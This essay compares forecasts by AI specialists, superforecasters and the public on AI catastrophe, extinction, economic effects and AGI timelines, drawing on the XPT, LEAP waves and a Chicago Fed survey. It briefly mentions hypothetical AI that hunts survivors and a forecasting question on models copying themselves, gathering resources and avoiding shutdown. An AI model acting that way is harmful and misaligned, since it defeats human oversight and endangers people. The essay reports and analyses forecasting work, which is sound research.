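The XPT's questions covered two sizes of disaster, catastrophe and extinction, as Karger explained to Rodriguez and Harris. A catastrophe meant the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify, since the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000, so it could include a few thousand people surviving on remote islands.

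Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median forecasts of AI specialists and superforecasters. The table also includes forecasts for nuclear war and for the total risk from all causes. Participants could revise their answers until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap in percentage points | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
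|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 4 | 2 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 11 | 2.2 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6 |

The expert figures in this table come from different groups of specialists. About 30 AI specialists answered the AI questions, nuclear specialists supplied the nuclear figures, and the totals draw on experts in several fields. As a result, the figures don't fit together well. The 12% for AI and the 8% for nuclear war already add up to the 20% total, which leaves nothing for pandemics.

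The same superforecasters forecast all the dangers, with 88 of them answering the AI questions, and their figures are more consistent. Their median forecasts for a catastrophe from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and natural disasters such as asteroid strikes add up to about 8%, close to their 9% for a catastrophe from any cause. But their medians for extinction from those four causes add up to only half of their 1% for extinction from any cause.

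### Compared with nuclear war and pandemics

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. But two very small probabilities are always close in percentage points, even if one is a hundred times the other. Measured as a ratio, the disagreement about AI still stands out for catastrophe but hardly does for extinction, where nuclear specialists' forecasts exceeded the superforecasters' by about the same factor as AI specialists' did.

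So the experts were more worried than the superforecasters about extinction from other causes as well as from AI. The nuclear specialists' forecast of 0.55% surprised one commenter on the announcement. It is more than five times the 0.1% that the philosopher Toby Ord had given for nuclear war destroying humanity's long-term potential by 2120, although Ord's estimate covers a broader outcome and a longer period. The institute also found that participants who gave high probabilities for AI tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the gap on AI may therefore reflect general pessimism.

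The groups had centuries of data on natural pandemics. Astral Codex Ten estimates that past outbreaks alone would imply about a 20% chance of a severe one by 2100. Experts forecast 8% and superforecasters 4%, and both are reasonable if modern medicine reduces the risk. The groups also gave similar answers about global warming, which scientists have modelled in detail, and about how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed more about events that have never happened.

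The XPT provides less evidence on engineered pathogens because the institute left the question out of the main tournament and asked it in a survey afterwards. Its funders worried that discussing the question could spread dangerous information. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.8% for an engineered pathogen and 1% for a natural one.

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Dividing their extinction figures by their catastrophe figures suggests that they expected roughly 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with 2% of nuclear ones. These percentages are only rough, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other. A plausible explanation, from Astral Codex Ten, is that people in bunkers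 and on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, whereas an AI could deliberately hunt for survivors.

An official who hears that superforecasters "worry more about nuclear war than about AI" should therefore ask which outcome they were forecasting.

### Nearer dates and other conditions

The XPT's participants also gave probabilities for 2030 and 2050.

| AI risk | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
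|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The gap between the two groups' forecasts grew in percentage points as the date got later, but shrank as a ratio. For extinction by 2030, the specialists' median was 1 in 5,000 and the superforecasters' was 1 in a million, a factor of 200. For extinction by 2100, the factor was only about 8. The factor of 200 may not mean much, since small changes to an answer form can shift probabilities this low by a lot. Still, neither group thought extinction was at all likely within eight years, and most of their practical disagreement was about the second half of the century.

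In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked what would happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. They defined AGI roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the economy just as deeply. Under that assumption, respondents' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among AI specialists.

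When the deadline moved to 2200, superforecasters forecast 3% and specialists 7%, which narrowed the gap between them from a factor of nine to a little over two.

Both groups also forecast the risk of extinction on the condition that world output grows by more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year. Superforecasters put the risk at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while specialists put it at 3% and 5%. Both sets of answers suggest that superforecasters were less dismissive of AI risk than their headline 0.38% implies, although they were less worried than the specialists under every condition. Only 21 to 23 specialists answered, and the survey didn't specify what counted as extinction, so the exact ratios aren't very reliable.

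The gap was also smaller among people who were good at predicting other participants' forecasts. In the best fifth of each group, the median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3% for specialists and 1.82% for superforecasters. For extinction, the medians were 0.24% and 0.088%.

The best fifth of the specialists was only five people, though. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored better than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts with one another.

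The two groups largely agreed about AI's near-term progress. There was little or no difference between their forecasts on three questions about how well AI would do by 2030 on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, also reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run. A specialist and a superforecaster could therefore expect the same test scores in 2030 but give probabilities of extinction that differed by a factor of eight.

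The two groups also mostly agreed about how to spend money. Before and after the tournament, participants divided an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the dangers, and both groups gave AI the largest share every time. They also divided $50 billion in an imaginary world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. In that case, the superforecasters' final answer put nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters saw AI as neglected at current levels of spending, even though they thought nuclear war deserved more in total. That seems right, and it means an official can't infer a group's spending priorities from its probabilities alone.

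### Smaller disasters

In LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. This is a much smaller harm than the catastrophes in the XPT.

| Group | Median probability by 2050 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 70% |
| Experts | 62% |
| Public | 35% |

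The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe less likely than the domain experts did, but they gave a serious AI accident within the next 25 years a probability eight points higher. That difference is not large and may be partly chance, but it suggests that superforecasters do consider AI dangerous. A catastrophe would have to kill more than 800 million people. Someone can be nearly certain that AI will cause a serious accident in that period and still think an accident sixteen million times as deadly is very unlikely.

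Both groups also agreed on timing, giving a 25% chance that such an event happens by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035, assuming it happens at all. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance by 2035 of 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters.

The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Autonomous or AI-assisted weapons were the next most common answer. The forecasters thought transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon were less likely sources.

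The public thought an AI disaster with 50 deaths was only half as likely as superforecasters did. That is strangely low, because people in the institute's test of percentages and odds gave a 5% chance of human extinction, five times the XPT superforecasters' figure for extinction from all causes. The two samples of the public were different, and the contrast may come more from the answer formats than from what people fear.

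### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

Respondents in the same wave estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe under two scenarios for 2030, one in which slow progress has made AI only a capable assistant and one in which rapid progress has made it match or surpass the best people at most tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' estimates without assuming either scenario.

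| AI catastrophe | Slow progress | No scenario | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

These are all experts' medians. The institute summarizes them as a roughly fivefold increase in risk from slow to rapid progress, which matches the forecasts for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, though from a very low starting point.

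In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents. Some expected these accidents to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Someone who expected this could consistently give a high probability to the 50-death event and a low one to catastrophe.

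As with any conditional forecast, the difference between the columns isn't the amount of risk a government would remove by slowing AI down.

The experts also forecast the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. Without assuming a particular pace of AI progress, the median expert put it at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the median for 2100 was 15%. To estimate AI's share of the risk, the institute divided each person's probability of an AI catastrophe by that person's total, which avoids comparing the medians of different people. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk this century to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

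Those shares depend on what counts as an AI catastrophe. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in everything else that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others saw large dangers that don't depend on AI. If two countries went to nuclear war after an AI system misread a radar signal, the first kind of expert would probably call it an AI catastrophe, while the second might call it a nuclear one. So some of the disagreement may be about how to classify a disaster that both expect.

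### Governments and crime

The ninth wave also covered harms much less severe than mass death. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

Forecasters who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that AI was already dangerous enough to restrict. They also pointed to enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction thought such restraint by companies would take the place of government action.

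To measure democratic backsliding, the institute used the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which rates countries from full democracies to authoritarian regimes. Among the ten largest economies, China and Russia have authoritarian ratings. When they didn't have to assume a scenario, both groups expected the number of authoritarian regimes among the ten to stay at about two through 2040.

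Under rapid progress, the experts' median forecast was less reassuring, with roughly a 25% chance that at least four of the ten states would be authoritarian and a 5% chance that at least five would be. Reaching four would mean that two of today's eight largest democracies, which include the US, India and Canada, had become authoritarian. Forecasters who gave high probabilities argued that AI would improve the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

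That is a large probability for such an extreme change. An official who looked only at the forecast that assumes no particular scenario would see two authoritarian states now and about two in 2040, and could easily conclude that the panel saw nothing to worry about.

For cybercrime, the experts forecast the losses that victims report to the FBI. The median forecasts under slow and rapid progress move further apart over time, from $35 billion and $50 billion for 2028 to $46 billion and $70 billion for 2031. Many panellists expected fake audio and video, automated targeting and personalised messages to make fraud easier, and the more pessimistic ones thought attackers would gain more from AI than defenders would.

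The typical expert expected losses to grow more slowly than they have in recent years, even under rapid AI progress. Reported losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, or about 27% a year. At that rate they would reach roughly $86 billion in 2031, well above the experts' median for the rapid-progress scenario, though the panel did give a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in that scenario. It isn't obvious why growth should slow if AI is making fraud easier.

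### Whether the gap has changed

LEAP's experts gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, while the XPT's AI specialists gave 12% in 2022. The two groups are too different for this gap to show that experts have become less worried. The XPT figure comes from a small group who had spent months discussing existential risk, in a tournament that drew heavily on the effective altruism movement. LEAP's panel is much larger and includes economists and policy specialists, and its members answer individually.

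The questions also differ. The XPT question was about catastrophes that AI causes, while the institute describes the events in LEAP's question both as "AI-related" and as "directly caused by AI". If terrorists used AI to design a virus, the deaths would count as "AI-related" but might not count as "directly caused by AI".

The forecasts for 2030 suggest that the experts may not have become less worried. The XPT's specialists gave 0.35% and LEAP's experts gave 0.3%, but the first forecast covered about eight years and the second only about four and a half. LEAP's experts therefore saw around 50% more risk per year. The two exercises were separate, however, and treating them as a trend would show a fall or a rise depending on which date one chose.

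There is even less evidence on superforecasters. The institute contacted a few XPT participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most of them hadn't changed their minds. Metaculus users raised their probability of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% between the summers of 2022 and 2023, but they are a different group and were more worried to begin with.

The summary of LEAP's ninth wave gives only the experts' median forecasts of catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the two groups has narrowed. If LEAP's superforecasters gave the same 2.13% median as the XPT's, the experts' median would now be 2.3 times as high, down from 5.6 times in 2022. But that whole change would come from the experts' forecasts, and LEAP's expert panel is different from the XPT's. If the superforecasters' median were about 0.9%, the ratio would be the same as in 2022. The organisers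 would need to ask the same people the same question again to find out whether either group has changed its views.

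## What the two groups forecast about benefits and economic change

Superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was much less likely than AI specialists did. They may worry less about AI, or they may expect it to change the world less, in both good and bad ways. Forecasts of benefits help distinguish these explanations, because if superforecasters only worried less, they would expect benefits at least as large as the specialists do.

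### Health, income and happiness

In LEAP's tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about benefits under slow and rapid AI progress. Web searches show no results from a later wave.

About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer deaths under rapid progress, but their forecasts for the two scenarios were closer together. The superforecasters may have expected less from rapid AI or more from health programmes that would go ahead without it, but the institute's summary doesn't include either group's medians, which would help show which explanation is right.

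Many forecasters doubted that drugs discovered by AI would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep these deaths high. Several thought AI might save more lives by making poor countries richer. The panel's growth forecasts offer only modest support for that hope. Under rapid progress, the median expert expected annual growth to rise from about 2% to 5% by 2050 in advanced economies, and from 4.4% in 2025 to close to 6% in developing ones, roughly what developing economies averaged in the 2000s. Some panellists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, leaving workers in poor ones without the usual way out of low-paid work.

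The median expert forecast that US life expectancy, now 79 years, would reach 85 by 2100 under slow AI progress and 95 under rapid progress. Those are gains of 6 and 16 years, compared with about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, a period as long as the one from 2023 to 2100. The rapid-progress forecast seems cautious for a world in which AI cuts years of research to months or days, though further gains are harder to achieve because saving an 80-year-old adds far fewer years to the average than saving a baby.

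The institute also asked how much the average American chatbot user would want to be paid to give up AI for a month. Experts and superforecasters both forecast about $450 in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. Panellists pointed out that a few heavy users dominate this average. For example, if nine people would accept $50 each and the tenth would want $4,050, the average is $450.

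Forecasters didn't expect these gains to make people much happier. When people around the world rated their lives from 0 to 10 in 2025, the average was 5.44. Most of the panel's medians for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, whatever the pace of AI, and no group's median exceeded 6.1 in any scenario. Forecasters noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the Covid-19 pandemic had moved the figure much.

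### Five groups forecast the US economy

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, contains the most detailed comparison of economic forecasts. It reports a survey of economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the American public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The questionnaire took eight hours on average.

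The researchers invited 4,866 experts to take the survey, and 147 (3%) completed it. After checking that respondents met their group's criteria, the researchers kept 69 economists, 27 company staff and 25 policy researchers. Superforecasters again took part at a much higher rate, with 38 of 54 participating. The survey was also completed by 401 members of the public. Nobel laureates and other famous economists had been invited, but only two people from that list were in the final sample. The economists who replied were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the economists' answers to correct for experience and continent.

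Karger and colleagues combine the company staff and the policy researchers into one group of "AI experts" for most results. Policy researchers make up almost half of that group, so it is hard to tell what the company staff think.

All the groups expected AI to advance a lot by 2030. The average economist gave LEAP's moderate scenario a 47% chance and its rapid scenario 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, AI experts 16.1% and the public 18.1%. The table shows the median forecasts for the economy around 2050, with growth averaged over 2045 to 2049.

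| Forecast for about 2050 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, no scenario | 2.5% | 3% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Annual growth, rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4% | 4.5% |
| Adults in the labour force, no scenario | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| Adults in the labour force, rapid progress | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, no scenario | 75% | 75% | 74.5% | 75% |
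| Wealth held by the richest 10%, rapid progress | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

For 2025 to 2029, every group's median growth forecast was 2.4% or 2.5% a year. This was close to the 2.4% of the previous five years but higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts the researchers collected. Those eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, partly because the population is ageing.

The economists and AI experts together expected growth of about 4% a year by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. An extra percentage point of growth compounds over time, and the researchers calculated that the economists' forecasts imply a US economy 25% larger in 2050 under rapid progress than under their forecasts that assumed no particular scenario. Still, the United States grew at about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, and no group expected anything like the 30% growth that some writers on AI consider possible. The economists'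 most common explanation was that new technologies take a long time to spread. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to have a visible effect on productivity.

AI experts differed most from the other specialists and the superforecasters on long-run economic growth. If AI progresses rapidly, a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of at least 10% a year by 2050. A quarter of superforecasters expected at least 5%, and a quarter of economists expected at least 4.5%.

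Even so, the AI experts' forecasts were far milder than some warnings from the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The median AI expert expected 8% in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with 6% for the median economist. Murphy and colleagues likewise reported that most forecasts in LEAP's early waves fell far short of laboratory leaders' predictions. Yet the median expert in those waves gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems by 2040. Karger and colleagues suggest that their participants may have stayed too close to past trends because the answer form displayed historical data prominently.

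### Fewer people working and more wealth at the top

Employment can fall a lot while unemployment rises only a little, because people who stop looking for a job no longer count as unemployed. The share of adults who have a job or are looking for one was 62.6% at the start of 2025. Economists expected it to fall to 58.3% by 2050, and to 55% if AI progress is rapid. The annual figure hasn't been below 60% since the 1960s, before women entered paid work in large numbers.

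Karger and colleagues estimate how much of the fall is due to AI by comparing the economists' forecasts under slow progress (59.2%) and rapid progress (55%). The 4.2-point gap equals about 11 million of the roughly 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, which they round to 10 million. They acknowledge that a world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways too, so this is only a rough estimate of AI's effect.

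When the researchers combined the economists' full distributions, they found about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force in 2050 under rapid progress. An official who planned only for the median forecast of 55% would be unprepared for tens of millions more people leaving work.

The richest tenth of American households held 71.2% of the country's wealth in 2023. Economists and AI experts expected this share to reach 80% by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, which would be the highest level since the late 1930s. Superforecasters expected 75% under the same scenario, hardly more than they expected when no scenario was specified.

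The typical household can get richer even as inequality rises. The median economist expected median household income, adjusted for inflation, to rise from $80,610 in 2023 to about $92,000 by 2050 under slow progress and $100,000 under rapid progress. AI experts expected only $95,000 in the rapid scenario, although they forecast much faster economic growth than the economists did. They also expected workers' share of economic output to fall further, from 55% to 40%, compared with the economists' 45%.

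Superforecasters also expected AI to assist with 33% of work hours in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 62% for economists and 60% for AI experts. But superforecasters expected white-collar jobs to shrink from about 20% of the labour force today to 16%, while economists expected almost no change. Perhaps superforecasters thought AI would replace office workers outright, leaving fewer human hours for it to assist.

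### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Karger and colleagues tried to measure whether economists disagree about growth more because they expect different AI scenarios or because they expect different growth within the same scenario. They split the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 into uncertainty and disagreement, as Murphy and colleagues did for LEAP, and then split the disagreement between these two sources. Economists' own uncertainty accounted for about 84% of the variation, disagreement about growth within a given scenario for 16%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen for only 0.3%.

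Those last two figures may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation. Two economists might both rule out rapid progress and expect growth of 2% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress. If one gives slow progress a 17% chance and the other gives it 60%, they would expect overall growth of about 2.5% and 2.2%, respectively. They disagree only about AI, but the method would count this as a disagreement about the economy. The effect is probably too small to overturn the result, since the middle half of the economists' growth forecasts ran from 2% to 3%. Researchers could remove the problem by asking for a full distribution in all three scenarios.

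### AI research and human-level AI

If AI systems get good enough at AI research, they could speed up the development of their successors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports related forecasts from LEAP's fourth wave, made in November and December 2025. Among other things, panellists forecast the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, but the test was small, and a commenter pointed out that the model had solved only five of 15 problems.

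Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in this wave. The large data centres used for AI and other computing had a capacity of 36 gigawatts in 2024. Experts expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 and superforecasters 86, a difference that could be due to chance. When the two groups disagreed, experts tended to expect more progress. But superforecasters were slightly more hopeful about young workers, expecting 10% of new staff at the largest technology companies in 2040 to have a year's experience or less, compared with the experts' 7.8% and about 7% today.

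By the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, superforecasters expected some kinds of progress sooner than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes forecasts of when AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2028, the experts' was 2030 and the public's was 2037.

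The groups also gave similar forecasts for when AGI will arrive. The question defined AGI as a commercial AI system that can beat a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system could cost no more than five times as much to run as a person would cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If so, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

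The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century. If it does, they gave a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065. Multiplying each of these by 80% gives overall chances of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s rather than in 2050. This date is approximate because it combines medians from different questions.

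### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The panel's expectations for AI rose in its first year, though the evidence for this is more about how much AI will matter than when AGI will arrive. In both the first and eighth waves, panellists forecast AI's importance by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two groups halved in nine months. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

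The Forecasting Research Institute gives no earlier AGI forecasts from the same panel. Karger and colleagues offer weaker evidence that timelines were getting shorter. The median economist in their survey gave rapid progress a 10% chance, while the median economist in LEAP's wave of February and March 2026 gave it 20%. Most of that difference could be because the two samples contained different people. LEAP's 2025 figure of 23% isn't evidence of a trend either, because titotal showed that it was a forecast of votes.

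### Smaller effects, or less worry

LEAP's panellists answered a shorter version of the economic survey in early 2026, so superforecasters can be compared with a larger group of experts. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each group's median under rapid progress and its median under slow progress. As in the Chicago study, "AI experts" are company staff and policy researchers.

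| Rapid minus slow, about 2050 | Economists | Computer scientists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | +1.5 | +2.8 | +3.5 | +1.0 | +2.2 |
| Adults in the labour force | −5.0 | −9.2 | −7.5 | −4.2 | 0 |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | +7.0 | +9.5 | +5.2 | +3.5 | +5.0 |

Superforecasters expected less extra economic growth than any other group, and a smaller rise in inequality. They expected a smaller fall in work than any of the experts did. Together with their forecasts of disease deaths, this suggests that the pattern in the catastrophe forecasts recurs, with superforecasters expecting rapid AI to have smaller effects, both good and bad, than AI specialists do. If they were only less worried about harm, their growth forecasts should have been at least as high as the specialists'.

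The comparison with economists is less clear. In the Chicago study, superforecasters' forecasts of growth and work changed slightly more between slow and rapid progress than economists' forecasts did. Inequality was the only topic on which superforecasters expected a clearly smaller effect in both surveys. Their views on the economy seem closer to those of economists than to those of people who work on AI.

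Superforecasters are also more optimistic that AI will be good for people. In LEAP's eighth wave, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. About half of the superforecasters thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, while more than two-thirds of the experts did. Superforecasters in the Chicago study expected Americans' average life satisfaction to rise slightly by 2050 however fast AI progressed, while economists expected it to stay the same or fall.

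Superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did, so doubts about the technology don't explain why they forecast smaller effects. On some questions, their forecasts were as high as the experts' or higher. In the ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute found them slightly more inclined than experts to expect a serious AI accident or attack. Under rapid progress, they expected AI to use 19.5% of US electricity by 2050, the same as AI experts and more than the economists' 15%.

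## Why the two groups disagree

The XPT's organisers paid participants to persuade each other, but hardly anyone changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute found this even among the most active participants. After four months, AI specialists still thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. This is puzzling because each group had good reason to take the other's forecasts seriously and move towards them.

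Perhaps the two groups disagree because they never had a proper argument. Astral Codex Ten quotes an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the debate who was more worried about AI than most. The debate covered 59 questions, and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 of them. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central points, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it was a mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation, and the person then accepted that the problem might be solvable.

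McCluskey wasn't impressed by the experts either. He didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any specialist he dealt with. But he came across only a small fraction of the 169 participants, so the best-informed people may have been on other teams.

### A longer argument between 22 people

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and a single subject. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited eleven "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about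 AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of these concerned participants.

The researchers picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between these two groups is much wider than the usual gap between experts and superforecasters. The study is more useful for learning what the arguments are about than for measuring how much experts and superforecasters disagree in general.

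The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics read recommended essays on AI risk and questioned specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

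| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the fall from 25% to 20% overstates how much the sceptics persuaded the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Those three would probably have lowered their forecasts without talking to a sceptic.

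Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. At the end of the study, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing every human would be extremely hard and distrusted long chains of theory with little evidence. Sceptics knew that the concerned group saw alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) as an unsolved technical problem and expected competition to make companies careless.

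Participants could summarise an argument without appreciating its strength, and some still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement. Nobody has tried a discussion that long, but 80 hours is already far more than any official panel is likely to get.

### Looking for a question that would change minds

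If the two sides disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030, their views should converge once they see what happened. The researchers and participants proposed about 250 questions and selected 33 for quick forecasts. For each one, participants gave the probability that the answer would be "yes", and then their probability of existential catastrophe if it was.

The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could, without human help, copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The forecasts of a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael show how much the answer would help.

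| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of existential catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if the answer is "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if the answer is "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two chances of "yes" into one figure of 22%, using the geometric mean of the odds. The gap to expect after the answer is therefore

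0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points,

which is only about one point smaller than the gap today. On the logarithmic scale that the researchers prefer, the question removes about 5% of the disagreement.

That sounds discouraging, but the method makes a large reduction very hard to get. Using Yael's own 31.5% chance of "yes", the expected gap is

0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7 points,

exactly the same as now. If Yael expected the evidence to make her less worried on average, she should be less worried already. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks "yes" is less likely than she does. So the 5% doesn't mean that nothing before 2030 could change anyone's mind. The median sceptic would raise the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if METR found these abilities, but gave that only a 1% chance.

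Some much-discussed topics were useless for this purpose. The median person on either side wouldn't change their forecast if the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or if the US government required companies to test AI systems before release. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, ten of the 22 people would become more worried and eight less. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

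For each side, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds by 2030. Sceptics would pay most attention if superforecasters became more worried, and concerned participants if leading alignment researchers became less worried. The median sceptic wouldn't react at all if the alignment researchers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of good new evidence, and weren't planning just to follow their friends. This helps explain why the two groups converged so little in the XPT, since people have little reason to change their forecasts in response to someone whose reasoning they distrust.

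These conditional forecasts can be unstable. One question described two separate events by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe if such events happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a fuller version, the median was 17%, below their initial 25%.

### Agreement over a thousand years

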